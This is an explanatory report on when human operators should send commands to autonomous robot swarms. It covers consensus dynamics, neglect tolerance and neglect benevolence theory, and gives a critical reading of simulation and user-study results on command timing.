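# When human operators should intervene in autonomous swarms

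## How swarms settle and why the timing of a command matters

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local rules, with no central plan. Each robot reacts to what it senses nearby and to what its neighbours do, and these reactions together produce the group's behaviour. Groups of software agents can work the same way. A swarm's operator, the person who supervises it and can send it commands, has to decide when to send a command as well as what to send. Timing matters because a swarm takes a while to settle after each command. Sometimes it performs better if the operator waits for a time before intervening, which researchers call neglect benevolence. This seems to conflict with an older finding that robots perform worse the longer people leave them alone.

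*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) was the first survey of this field and is still a good guide to it. It divides the subject into communication with the swarm, the display of its state, and the methods of controlling it. The level of automation and the timing of commands come up in all three. When the survey was written, only a handful of studies had looked at timing, and those relied on simulation.

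### Flocking, rendezvous and dispersion

In a robot team that is not a swarm, each robot has explicit goals and a plan, and could often do something useful alone, such as searching its own part of a collapsed building. The members of a swarm are probably useful only when they work together.

Flocking is the best-known case. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, animated a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. Each simulated bird followed three rules: keep clear of its neighbours, match their velocity, and stay near their centre. Robot swarms use variants of these rules (repel, align, attract), usually with a distance attached to each, so that a robot backs away from a neighbour that is too close and moves towards one that is too far away.

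Rendezvous gathers the whole swarm in one place. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) describes a version in which each robot moves towards the centre of a circle drawn around itself and the neighbours it can communicate with, avoiding any move that would break an existing link. No robot knows the meeting point in advance. In dispersion, robots move away from obstacles and from one another until these repulsions balance, which spreads them over the area they need to cover.

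All three are emergent behaviours, patterns of the whole group that no one has programmed into any single robot. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also includes the transitions between patterns in the definition. This is useful here because, after sending a command, the operator has to judge the swarm while it is still changing from the old pattern to the new one.

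### How a swarm comes to agree

The alignment rule is an example of consensus, a process in which each agent repeatedly averages its value with its neighbours' until all agree. The value might be a heading, a position or a sensor reading. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the mathematics. In one popular version, a robot with heading $x_i$ and a set $N_i$ of neighbours takes as its next heading the plain average of its own and theirs:

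$$x_i(k+1) = \frac{1}{1+|N_i|}\Big(x_i(k) + \sum_{j \in N_i} x_j(k)\Big)$$

For example, four robots are in a line, and each can sense only the robots next to it. The operator orders them north (0 degrees), but Robot 1 has a faulty compass and turns east (90 degrees). The averaging then changes their headings, in degrees, as follows.

| Round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Largest gap |
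|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 24.2 | 11.7 | 5 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 21.2 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| 14 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 0.8 |

Robot 4 does not turn until the third round, because influence travels one link per round. The four headings take fourteen rounds to come within a degree of one another. They end up at 18 degrees rather than the plain mean of 22.5, because robots at the ends of the line have fewer neighbours and so carry less weight.

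Now suppose the operator orders the swarm east after round 3. The three sound robots turn to 90 degrees, the faulty one turns to 180, the gap returns to 90 degrees, and the fourteen rounds start over. An operator who sent a new heading every three rounds would never see the gap fall below 26 degrees, even if each order was sensible. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, observed the same mechanism in a simulated swarm of 40 robots, where each new heading command introduced errors that took several rounds of averaging to remove.

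The simulated robots averaged once every two seconds, so fourteen rounds would take 28 seconds. They also keep moving while they disagree, which can cause the real damage. At the simulation's speed of half a metre per second, two robots heading in directions at right angles to each other separate by about 0.7 metres every second. With a sensing range of 4 metres, a pair that started side by side would lose sight of each other in under six seconds if nothing turned them back, so the robots need to agree quickly enough to stay within range.

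When drift dominates, the swarm fragments into groups that no longer sense or influence one another. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that a disconnected network cannot reach agreement, except in the trivial case where all the robots agreed to begin with. How close a swarm is to fragmenting depends on its connectivity. The standard measure of connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. This square matrix has each robot's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 wherever two robots share a link, and 0 elsewhere. The eigenvalue is zero when the network is disconnected.

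The connectivity is about 0.59 for the line of four robots. Joining the two ends to make a ring raises it to 2, and the headings in the example then come within a degree in five rounds. Linking every robot to every other raises it to 4, and one round is enough. In the basic continuous-time form of consensus, disagreement on a connected network with two-way links is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_2 t}$, where $\lambda_2$ is the connectivity.

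Swarms of a thousand robots do not all settle in the same time. Olfati-Saber and colleagues cite a network of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, in which rewiring some local links into long-range ones can raise the connectivity more than 1,500-fold. Robots that sense only what is near them do not automatically get those long-range links, and their network changes as they move. A waiting time that suits a tight flock may be far too short for a spread-out one.

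### Why people intervene, and how

Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to interrupt a swarm despite these drawbacks. The autonomy has shortcomings that a person can recognise and correct, like the faulty compass above. The operator may have information that the swarm lacks, such as a radio report that the missing hiker has turned up elsewhere. And goals change during a mission, so even a swarm that is working perfectly may need to be redirected.

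The survey also groups the ways of commanding a swarm into four types. An operator can switch the swarm from one behaviour to another, say from dispersion to rendezvous. Walker compares the operator to a switch, because between inputs the swarm follows only its local rules. The operator can instead keep the behaviour and change its parameters, which can have a surprisingly large effect. In a model of animal groups by Iain Couzin and colleagues, changing the radii of three zones (repulsion, orientation and attraction) was enough to turn a milling crowd into a rotating ring or a parallel flock.

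Another method is to steer a few robots, called leaders, and let their influence spread. Under the consensus rule, if one robot holds its heading fixed, all the others in a connected network eventually adopt it. If two robots hold different headings fixed, the swarm never reaches agreement, which is a risk when steering several leaders at once. Finally, the operator can alter the environment, usually virtually, by placing beacons or digital "pheromones" that nearby robots respond to. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) groups the methods into two broader categories, direct (choosing algorithms and controlling leaders) and indirect (adjusting variables or the environment).

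Some groups, such as flocks of wild animals and schools of fish, cannot take commands from an operator. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) studies this case with a simulated group that people steer through a single helper, which acts like a sheepdog. The operator has to wait both for the helper to get into position and for the flock to respond.

The control method affects how much timing matters. Switching behaviours affects every robot at once, and Kolling and colleagues think timing and prediction are the main problems with this method. A beacon affects only the robots that pass it, but it continues to affect them. Even so, untrained operators did better on a foraging task by switching behaviours than by placing beacons, so disturbing the whole swarm can still be the better choice.

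### Robots that get worse when left alone

Before researchers studied swarms, work on one person controlling many robots mostly assumed that the robots were independent and that each needed attention every so often. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) measured how well robots perform without that attention. In the study, 32 students guided simulated robots through mazes of varying complexity, and had to leave a robot alone for up to 40 seconds while they drove a second one or did arithmetic. Performance fell as the neglect grew longer and the mazes more complex. For a robot under joystick control, it fell to zero after about half a second because the robot stopped when the student let go.

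Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, call this period the neglect time, $NT$. The interaction time, $IT$, is how long the operator then needs to bring the robot back to its peak. Together they limit the number of similar, independent robots that one person can manage, a number known as fan-out:

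$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If a robot can run unattended for 60 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can serve three others before returning to it, for a total of four robots. If the mission demands a higher standard and the acceptable neglect time drops to 30 seconds, the formula gives 2.5, so the operator can manage two. The operator can manage only one joystick robot, because it tolerates just half a second of neglect. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that earlier studies found a practical range of eight to twelve robots per operator.

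This arithmetic doesn't apply to a swarm because one order can go to every robot. Telling a flock to turn takes the same effort with ten robots as with a thousand, provided that the flock stays together and its members work out the details among themselves. But fan-out assumes that robots are independent. Crandall and colleagues count robots as independent only if the performance of one does not depend on the performance of another, and robots in a swarm don't meet this condition because they work by responding to one another.

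### Swarms that improve when left alone

Neglect benevolence is the property that delaying an operator's command can improve a swarm's performance. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* for the idea that an operator may need to let a swarm's algorithms stabilise before issuing new commands. Their experiment provided the first evidence for it. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined it in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* and proved it for one class of systems.

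Kolling and colleagues call neglect benevolence "in some sense the converse" of neglect tolerance. It is not an exact converse, because neglect tolerance is how long performance stays acceptable without attention, while neglect benevolence concerns whether a later command would do better than an earlier one. A swarm can easily have both, at different times after the same command.

In the four-robot example, waiting helps for the first 28 seconds after the order to go north, since each round brings the headings closer together. By then the robots have agreed on a heading of 18 degrees, and further waiting will not turn them north. After 100 metres of travel they would be about 31 metres off course. If the mission can tolerate an error of 10 metres, the operator has roughly a minute from the original order before the flock strays too far. A correction makes most sense between about 30 seconds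 and a minute after that order, and it will need another fourteen rounds to take effect.

That window does not always exist. If the permitted error were halved, the flock would be out of bounds at about the moment it settled. If there were a cliff in front of robot 1, the operator should act immediately, whatever the effect on the consensus. A swarm may also settle quickly and then run for an hour without trouble, in which case timing hardly matters.

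*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes monitoring both properties during a mission. It suggests estimating the current neglect benevolence from the time since the last intervention, how cohesive the swarm is, and how closely it follows the intended direction. The paper reports no test of this proposed control system.

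Fan-out matters again when the swarm is divided. An operator with five separate sub-swarms can attend to one while another settles. This is harder if the sub-swarms still interfere with each other, because an order to one can unsettle the rest. Kolling and colleagues conjecture that steering through leaders will demand more frequent attention, while switching behaviours will make waiting more valuable and let the operator stay away for longer. They had no experiments comparing the methods on this point.

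The best time to intervene therefore depends on how fast agreement spreads through the network, what counts as good performance for the mission, and whether the operator can tell a swarm that is still settling from one that has gone wrong. Always waiting for the swarm to settle is too simple a rule, and so is correcting it as soon as something looks wrong.

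## What theory proves about the best moment to act

An operator can calculate exactly how long to wait if someone can specify how the swarm moves and what counts as good performance. Nagavalli and colleagues did this in 2014 for a mission that changes while the swarm is still carrying out an earlier order, where the operator has one command to send and must choose when to send it. Sycara, a co-author, describes the task in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016) as diverting the swarm from its current path onto a new one.

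### The definition and the theorem

The definition starts from the swarm's dynamics (including any automatic controllers), a performance measure such as the time to reach the goal, a single human input, and the states that the operator would accept as the goal. A state here means whatever one needs to know to predict the swarm's next movements, such as the positions of all its robots. Let $J(x,s)$ be the total cost, for example the minutes until arrival, if the swarm is now in state $x$ and the operator waits for a time $s$ before sending the command. The state $x$ is neglect benevolent if some delay $s > 0$ gives

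$$J(x,s) < J(x,0)$$

A system exhibits neglect benevolence if, in at least one state, sending the command now gives a worse result than sending it later. This is a weak requirement. The optimal input time is the delay that minimizes $J$.

The 2014 paper proved that neglect benevolent states exist for what its abstract calls "a class of linear dynamical systems". Sycara names the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. A simple system of this kind obeys

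$$\dot{x} = A(x - g)$$

where $g$ is the goal set by the current order and $A$ is a fixed matrix. "Linear" means that a swarm twice as far from its goal moves towards it twice as fast. "Time-invariant" means that $A$ never changes, and "stable" means that the swarm ends up at $g$ wherever it starts. A new command replaces $g$ and leaves $A$ alone.

Consensus on a fixed, connected network has nearly this form. Robots can form a shape if each has an assigned place in it and they average their displacements from those places instead of their headings. Sycara's slides show a circle and a letter S made this way. In the basic version with two-way links, the averaging never moves the centre of the group, so it stabilises the shape but not the location.

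### Why a delay can save time

An example invented for this report shows where the gain comes from. A swarm's centre is $x$ metres along a corridor. It starts at 0 under an order to go to 10, and its speed in metres per minute equals the distance it has left, $10 - x$, so it sets off at 10 metres a minute and slows down as it approaches. At the start, the operator learns that the swarm should go to 6 instead, give or take 0.1 metres. Once the operator sends the new command, the swarm's speed equals its distance from 6.

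At that speed, reducing a distance of $d$ metres to 0.1 metres takes $\ln(d/0.1)$ minutes. Until the command, the swarm's position after $s$ minutes is $10(1 - e^{-s})$. These formulas give the following results.

| Command sent (min) | Position then (m) | Time still needed (min) | Total time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| 0.5 | 3.93 | 3.03 | 3.53 |
| 0.8 | 5.51 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
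| 0.892 | 5.90 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 7.77 | 2.87 | 4.37 |
| 3 | 9.50 | 3.56 | 6.56 |

If the operator sends the command at once, the swarm keeps slowing down until it reaches the 6-metre mark, and it spends more than half of the four minutes on the last metre. If the operator waits, the swarm keeps following the old order and reaches the mark at about 4 metres a minute. Sending the command at that moment stops the swarm in the right place, after less than a quarter of the time.

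The general rule follows from splitting the total into the delay $s$ and the time $R(s)$ that the swarm still needs once the command arrives. A slightly longer delay lowers the total only if

$$-\frac{dR}{ds} > 1$$

So waiting helps only while $R$, the time still needed to reach the new goal, falls by more than a minute for each minute waited. In the corridor, $R$ falls at a rate of $(10-x)/(6-x)$, the swarm's speed under the old order divided by its speed under the new one. This rate is 1.67 at the start, where a minute of waiting would take well over a minute off the rest of the journey, and 5 at 5 metres. Once the swarm has passed the goal, $R$ rises, and any further delay adds both the delay itself and the time needed to come back to the total.

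A command sent just 0.1 minutes after the best moment raises the total from 0.89 to about 2.0 minutes, and one sent 0.1 minutes before it raises the total to about 2.5. Both are still much better than acting at once. Any delay of up to $\ln 4$, or 1.39 minutes, beats an immediate command here, so an operator with only a rough sense of timing would gain by waiting.

The advantage disappears if the new goal is somewhere else. If the operator wants the swarm at 12, the old order moves it in the right direction, but more slowly than the new order would, since $10 - x$ is always less than $12 - x$. Waiting a minute raises the total time from 4.79 to 5.04 minutes. If the new goal is at −6, the old order moves the swarm away from it, and the same delay raises the total from 4.09 to 5.81 minutes.

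It also disappears if the swarm moves at a constant speed. At a steady 2 metres a minute, the swarm gets within 0.1 metres of the 6-metre mark after 2.95 minutes, whether the operator sends the command at the start or just before it arrives. Each minute of waiting takes a minute off the time still needed, so waiting makes no difference until the swarm overshoots.

Real robots are somewhere in between, because they have a top speed but may also slow down near a target. If the corridor swarm could never exceed 1 metre a minute, it would take 7.3 minutes with an immediate command and 5.9 with a perfectly timed one. The remaining saving comes from the slow final approach, so it depends heavily on how close to the goal the swarm has to get. In the original version, with no speed limit, the saving falls from 3.2 minutes to 1.1 if the swarm only has to come within 1 metre of the goal, and rises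 to 5.5 if it has to come within 1 centimetre. Some of the benefit of waiting in linear models therefore comes from the assumption that robots slow down as they near their goals, and waiting would save less time with a controller that slowed them less.

### How near the old path has to pass

A swarm in a corridor must pass through every point between its start and its destination, but on an open floor it can miss the new goal. Suppose the swarm is heading straight for a point 10 metres away under the same speed rule, and the new goal is 6 metres along that line but some distance to one side.

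| New goal's distance from the path (m) | Total if sent at once (min) | Best delay (min) | Total with best delay (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.09 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 4.11 | 0.86 | 3.19 |
| 2 | 4.15 | 0.69 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 4.28 | 0.22 | 4.26 |
| 5 | 4.36 | 0 | 4.36 |

Missing the new goal by one metre removes most of the saving, and at 5 metres waiting gains nothing. The best moment to act depends on a circle whose diameter runs from the swarm's present position to its old goal. Unless the swarm is already within tolerance, waiting helps exactly as long as the new goal is inside this circle. The circle shrinks as the swarm advances, and the operator should send the command when its edge reaches the new goal, a little before the swarm's closest approach. In the 2-metre case, the swarm should turn at the 5-metre mark, not the 6-metre one.

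The best moment to act also depends on the performance measure. In that 2-metre case, the best-timed command gets the swarm there about 20 seconds sooner than an immediate one, but the swarm travels about 7.2 metres instead of 6.3. If battery life matters more than time, the operator should send the command at once. The definition of neglect benevolence has to include a performance measure because the same state can qualify when measured by time but not by distance.

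The corridor also suggests why the theorem holds, though the published proof may argue differently. Running the old order backwards for a minute from the new goal gives a state from which the old order would carry the swarm exactly through that goal one minute later. An operator who waits that minute can send the new command when the swarm is at the goal. If the operator sends it immediately instead, the swarm approaches the goal more and more slowly and never quite reaches it. With a tight enough tolerance, the immediate command must take longer than a minute, so the state is neglect benevolent. The argument works for any stable linear system and any two different goals, because a linear system can always be run backwards.

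### Calculating the time for a formation

The circle rule relies on every part of the swarm's state settling at the same rate, which is rarely true of a formation. In the earlier example of four robots in a line, the fastest component of a disturbance dies out nearly six times as fast as the slowest under the continuous form of consensus. Because the rates differ, the swarm follows a curved path back to its old shape. One part of the shape may be close to what the operator wants when another has already gone past it, so the best moment to act is a compromise that is hard to judge by eye.

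The 2014 paper gave a mathematical characterisation of the optimal time and an algorithm for finding it. For each possible moment, the algorithm predicts where the old order will have taken the swarm, works out how long the new goal would take from there, and adds the delay. It then picks the moment with the smallest total. Hussein and colleagues consider the algorithm complex, because it needs the swarm's convergence time for inputs at different moments, and suggest empirical estimates instead. For a linear system with a known matrix, standard formulas give the predictions. Without a reliable model, an operator may have to rely on an estimate.

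Nagavalli and colleagues applied the method to formation control. In the example that Sycara presents, a command at 10.0 seconds came too early, and the optimal moment was 20.6 seconds. These are the times when the command was given, not when the swarm arrived, so we can't tell from them how much time the operator saved by waiting. But the example shows that the best delay can be long enough for a person to act on. An operator could plausibly time a command 20 seconds ahead, but not if the whole effect lasted half a second.

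The analysis also showed that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator delays. In the corridor, if the swarm must be at 6 within three minutes, a command sent immediately gets it there more than a minute late. The operator has to send the command between 0.69 and 1.10 minutes after the start. The swarm will miss any deadline between 0.89 and 4.09 minutes if the operator acts at once or waits too long.

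In the summer of 2014 Robert Thome, a student whose advisers included Sycara and Nagavalli, tried the idea on small wheeled research robots called TurtleBots. The project built on the method of Nagavalli and colleagues. Each robot shared its position with its neighbour, and a modified consensus algorithm determined how the group should form a shape. A proportional controller, which drives a robot faster the further it is from its target, then moved each one into place. The robots began to form a square, and a second command switched them to a line.

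The measure was the time to reach the operator's formation. The software calculated how long the robots would take to reach the original shape and the new one, and used this to choose when to send the second command. Thome reported a successful demonstration on physical robots but gave no times for early and late commands, so the project does not establish how much time the procedure saves on them. The proportional controller also matters because it slows the robots' final approach, which makes waiting valuable in the corridor.

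### When an early command splits the swarm

Sycara also presents a simulation in which the operator must move a swarm to a new goal area. When the operator sent the command as soon as the goal arose, the swarm split and only four robots reached the area. All the robots reached it when the operator delayed the command.

The corridor example could not produce this result, because a stable linear system has a single resting state for each command. Bad timing can delay its arrival there but cannot prevent it, and the missing robots in the simulation were not just late. When a swarm fragments, the links through which the robots influence each other change, so the equation that described the swarm no longer applies. The theorem assumes that the equation stays fixed, so it does not explain the split.

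A swarm whose links depend on distance can have several resting states under the same command, one in which it stays whole and others in which it splits. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, 2017) illustrates the idea for changes to a swarm's parameters with basins of attraction, the regions of states that lead to the same final pattern. If an operator sends a command at the wrong moment, the swarm may be in a basin that leads to a split, and waiting longer will not bring it back together.

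To use the first mechanism, the operator needs to know the new goal and whether the old path will pass near it. The second depends mainly on whether the swarm is holding together well enough to survive a change of course, and it can justify a delay even when the new goal is far from the old path. If the corridor swarm had to turn back to −6, waiting would make it arrive later, but an operator might still wait to avoid losing robots.

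The fastest moment to redirect a swarm may also be the most dangerous, because the swarm may pass closest to its new goal while it is stretched out and weakly connected. In that case, the 2014 optimum depends on whether the performance measure counts the robots that never arrive. If the measure is the time until the first robot arrives, a split swarm could score very well.

### How far the theorem reaches

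Some descriptions of neglect benevolence go much further than the proof. Sycara writes that human input "very often" harms a swarm that is coordinating itself. Kolling lists the kinds of systems that have the property, starting with "most swarm systems", including rendezvous, deployment and foraging, then stable linear time-invariant systems, and leaves a third entry open. The theorem covers only the linear systems. The first entry may well be right, but it is unproved and rests on the observation that swarms stabilise over time and that operators can disturb them. Nagavalli's doctoral thesis, summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *PhD Thesis Defense*, makes the more cautious claim that a delay is "sometimes" beneficial.

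Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that neglect benevolent states exist. How often a swarm is in one depends on the goals operators actually choose, but the circle rule gives a rough idea. Ten robots on flat ground have twenty position coordinates, so the circle becomes a ball in twenty dimensions. Suppose all the coordinates settle at the same rate and someone picks the new formation at random from all formations at least as close to the present one as the old goal is. The chance that waiting helps is then one in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. If the new goal is instead a small random adjustment to an old goal that is still far away, the chance is close to one half, although the saving would usually be slight.

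Operators don't pick formations at random, so neither figure predicts what would happen on a mission. A person may often want a shape that the swarm is about to pass through, such as a half-completed turn or a partly expanded ring. But the calculation shows that a system can have neglect benevolence even when operators should send almost every command immediately, at least if only the time to reach the goal matters. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, describe the 2014 result modestly, saying it shows that input given too early to a "simple swarm" can lead to a worse outcome.

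The method also needs an accurate model of the dynamics. Suppose the operator of the corridor swarm calculates the best delay as 0.89 minutes, but the swarm responds twice as fast as the model predicts. The swarm is already past 8 metres when the command arrives, and the total time is 2.46 minutes, compared with 2.05 for an immediate command. If the swarm responds half as fast as predicted, waiting 0.89 minutes gives a total of 7.25 minutes, which is still better than 8.19 for an immediate command, but the total would have been only 1.78 with the correct delay. An operator who is unsure of the swarm's speed therefore has some reason to send the command earlier than the model recommends, because waiting too long can be worse than not waiting at all.

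Nagavalli's thesis shows that, in an adversarial setting, changing just the timing of some robots' updates can shift the point on which the whole swarm agrees. A model that assumes regular updates could therefore be wrong about both where the swarm is going and how fast.

The corridor example makes two further simplifications. First, its swarm has no momentum and can slow from 4 metres a minute to almost nothing instantly. A heavy robot or a fast drone would need time to brake, so the operator would have to send the command earlier. Second, the command takes effect everywhere at the same time, whereas a command that spreads from a leader may take a long time, depending on the method. Sycara compares two methods. In the example shown, the command took 20 iterations to spread when robots explicitly passed the leader's order along, and 4,000 when the leader influenced its neighbours only through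 ordinary consensus, so a delay calculated for one method would not work for the other.

Waiting can also change what a command can do. In the corridor, the command works equally well at any moment, and only the swarm's position when it is given matters. Ashcraft and colleagues simulated a different case, a swarm modelled on honeybees, in which robots explore possible sites, report back to a hub and gradually settle on one. The operator could place a beacon that attracted exploring robots. Few robots are still exploring later in the process, so this beacon tends to have influence only near the beginning, and an operator who waited for the swarm to settle would have almost no robots left to steer. A stronger beacon, which also redirected some of the robots waiting at the hub, kept some influence until the swarm had chosen.

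Finally, the theory assumes one command and one known new goal. If another change of plan is likely, the best moment for the current command depends on what comes after it. Nagavalli (2017) extended the problem to sequences of behaviours in *On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals*. If the operator doesn't yet know the new goal, there is no optimal time to calculate. Even when there is one, an operator in the field may have no means of computing it, although Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* that people can learn to approximate it.

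## Experiments on waiting and on operators' sense of timing

The theorem covers an operator who knows how the swarm moves and where it should go next, but people in experiments have had to judge both by watching a screen. The experimental evidence that operators get better results by leaving a swarm alone for longer is weaker than later summaries suggest. The evidence that people can learn to time a command is stronger, though they tend to send it too early.

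### A search with forty robots

Walker and colleagues ran the first experiment in 2012. They gave 21 people from the Pittsburgh area ten minutes of training and asked them to steer 40 simulated robots around an open area of 100 by 100 metres to look for 40 coloured targets. Each participant had a worksheet that rated six regions by how many targets they held, but the screen did not show the boundaries between them. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, each from within 4 metres, so a scattered swarm could pass a target without finding it.

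The operator could stop the robots, give them all a new heading, or switch on flocking constraints. The constraints pushed robots apart if they were closer than 1.5 metres and pulled them together if they were more than 3 metres apart.

New headings caused most of the disruption. Each robot misread the ordered direction by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 68 or 80 degrees, depending on how one reads the paper's notation. Typically, seven to ten of the forty robots would set off more than 90 degrees off course, and the swarm then had to return to a common heading by averaging. The researchers needed some error for the consensus to correct, but the size they chose determined much of the benefit of leaving the swarm alone. If the robots had misread their orders by five degrees, a new heading would hardly have disturbed them.

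Robots estimated their neighbours' headings by watching them move, but a robot shuffling sideways to fix its spacing gives a misleading reading. Walker and colleagues therefore left the constraints off after each new heading, and the operator also had to decide when the swarm was ready for them.

Every participant did the search three times, on different maps and in random order. One search had no delay, and another had a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, so operators saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after sending it. At half a metre per second, the robots had moved 5 metres by the time their picture reached the screen, and they moved another 5 before a command sent in response could reach them.

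The remaining search had the same delay plus a predictive display, which drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot, where it would be in 20 seconds if it kept its heading and speed. After the operator sent a new command, the display predicted movement only up to the moment when the robots would carry it out. Three seconds after a command, for example, the shadows were 17 seconds ahead of the delayed picture, or 7 seconds ahead of the real robots.

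| Average per search | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of the target-rich region (m²/s) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Heading commands | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

(The two figures of 18.86 are separate results. If both are right, the participants found 396 targets between them with 396 heading commands.)

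With the plain delay, people sent 36% fewer heading commands and the swarm's connectivity was about a third higher. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because operators who had to wait for the result of one command gave the swarm more time to stabilise before the next. But these operators also found 16% fewer targets (p = .021). If the extra waiting did help the search, the delay's other effects outweighed that benefit.

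A delay makes operators wait, but it also gives them out-of-date information and makes their commands arrive late, so the experiment can't separate the effect of waiting from these other effects. The researchers chose which searches had the delay but let the operators decide how long to wait.

With the predictive display, operators sent almost as few commands as they did with the plain delay, and the swarm was just as well connected, but they found nearly as many targets as they did with no delay. They found about 0.7 targets per heading command with no delay and 1.0 with the display. So people can send about a third fewer commands without losing much, as long as they can see roughly where the robots are going. This could be valuable for an operator managing several sub-swarms.

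Even so, people found the most targets in the version of the search where they gave the most commands and the swarm was least connected.

The gap in connectivity may also be partly due to when it was measured. The graph in the paper plots connectivity at the end of each heading command. Commands lasted longer under the delay, so those measurements came later in the swarm's recovery. If a swarm regains connectivity over time, it will be better connected after 30 seconds than after 10, even if waiting has no lasting benefit.

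Walker and colleagues concluded that the display removed the harm from the delay, because results with it did not differ significantly from those with no delay (p = .467 for targets). This is a weak argument with only 21 people. Assuming the p-values come from paired t-tests, the data are consistent with anything from a gain of about 1.8 targets to a loss of 3.8 compared with no delay, and the delay without the display caused a loss of 3.1. The paper also does not directly compare the delay with and without the display, which would test whether the display helped. It probably did help, since it recovered most of the loss in targets and about half of the loss in coverage, but this evidence does not show that the problem of latency is solved.

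The shadows were also least reliable while the swarm was settling. They showed where each robot would go if it continued in a straight line, without accounting for the averaging. Just after a new heading took effect, when many robots were still pointing the wrong way, the display would have exaggerated how much the swarm would scatter. An operator who trusted it then might well have intervened unnecessarily.

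### Two ways to use the constraints

Participants varied widely in how often they used the flocking constraints. Walker and colleagues divided the searches into three equal groups according to how often the operator applied constraints after commanding a new heading. Operators did so after at least 78% of their heading commands in the top group and less than 45% in the bottom group.

Operators who seldom used the constraints let the robots' headings settle, and 74% of their heading commands ended in consensus. Their swarms were looser, though, and had less ground within range of six robots at once (p = .040). Operators who nearly always used the constraints had better-connected swarms that strayed further from the ordered heading (p = .011).

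The groups did not differ in the number of targets found. In the IEEE conference version of the study, Walker and colleagues call the two strategies "equally successful" and describe both as ways of exploiting neglect benevolence. That reading is generous, because operators who cut consensus short found as many targets as those who waited for it. The comparison does show that this swarm could not have accurate headings and tight spacing at the same time, so whether waiting for consensus improved its performance depends on which of the two is measured.

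The delay did not make operators more patient about applying the constraints, either. They waited more than 20 seconds before applying them in only 27% of cases with the delay and 30% with the predictive display. Neither figure differed significantly from the one for searches with no delay. In the other cases, operators applied the constraints before they could see what their heading command had done. Perhaps the constraints seemed safe to apply at any time, because they hold the swarm together and do not send it anywhere new.

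### Whether frequent commanders did worse

Later accounts describe the 2012 result more strongly. In his 2017 dissertation, Walker writes that operators who issued commands frequently "showed lower levels of performance" than those who let the swarm adjust. The 2015 survey of the field makes the same statement in almost the same words.

The symposium paper that contains the figures above does not support this, at least if performance means finding targets. It does not compare people who commanded often with people who commanded rarely. It compares the three conditions, and the condition with the most commands also had the most targets found. More frequent commands did go with lower connectivity. The paper also concludes that they reduced coverage, but coverage of the target-rich region was highest in the searches with the most commands, and the test of total coverage concerned constraints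 rather than command frequency.

Three versions of the work came out in 2012: the symposium paper, the IEEE paper, and *Neglect benevolence in human-swarm interaction with communication latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), from a conference that December. All three describe the same task and the same findings about the delay and the display, so they appear to report one experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. None of the abstracts mentions worse performance by operators who gave commands frequently.

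People who had helped run the experiment wrote the survey, and they may have had a breakdown by operator in mind. That breakdown would not settle whether frequent commands cause poor performance, because they can also result from it. An operator whose swarm has just split will send more commands to put it back together.

The best way around this is to assign people at random to interfaces that allow more or fewer commands. Ashcraft and colleagues came close to doing so with their simulated honeybee swarm, in which 100 robots had about 16 minutes to settle on the best of several sites. Of the 36 participants, a third could have eight beacons in place at once, a third could have only one, and a third had one beacon and software that restricted its effect. Everyone did one trial with a correct map, one with a map that left out some sites, including the best, and one with a map that gave the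 wrong quality for most or all sites. The eight-beacon group placed an average of 19.5 beacons a minute, and the one-beacon group placed 4.9.

| Trials in which the swarm chose the best site | Up to eight beacons | One beacon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct map | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Best site missing from map | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Site qualities wrong | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| All trials | 25 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

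Frequent commands seem to have done harm when the operator already had a correct map. In four of those twelve trials, the swarm failed to settle on any site in time. Across all the trials, this failure occurred seven times with eight beacons and once with one beacon. Ashcraft and colleagues saw operators prevent a decision by constantly placing beacons, the kind of interference that neglect benevolence predicts.

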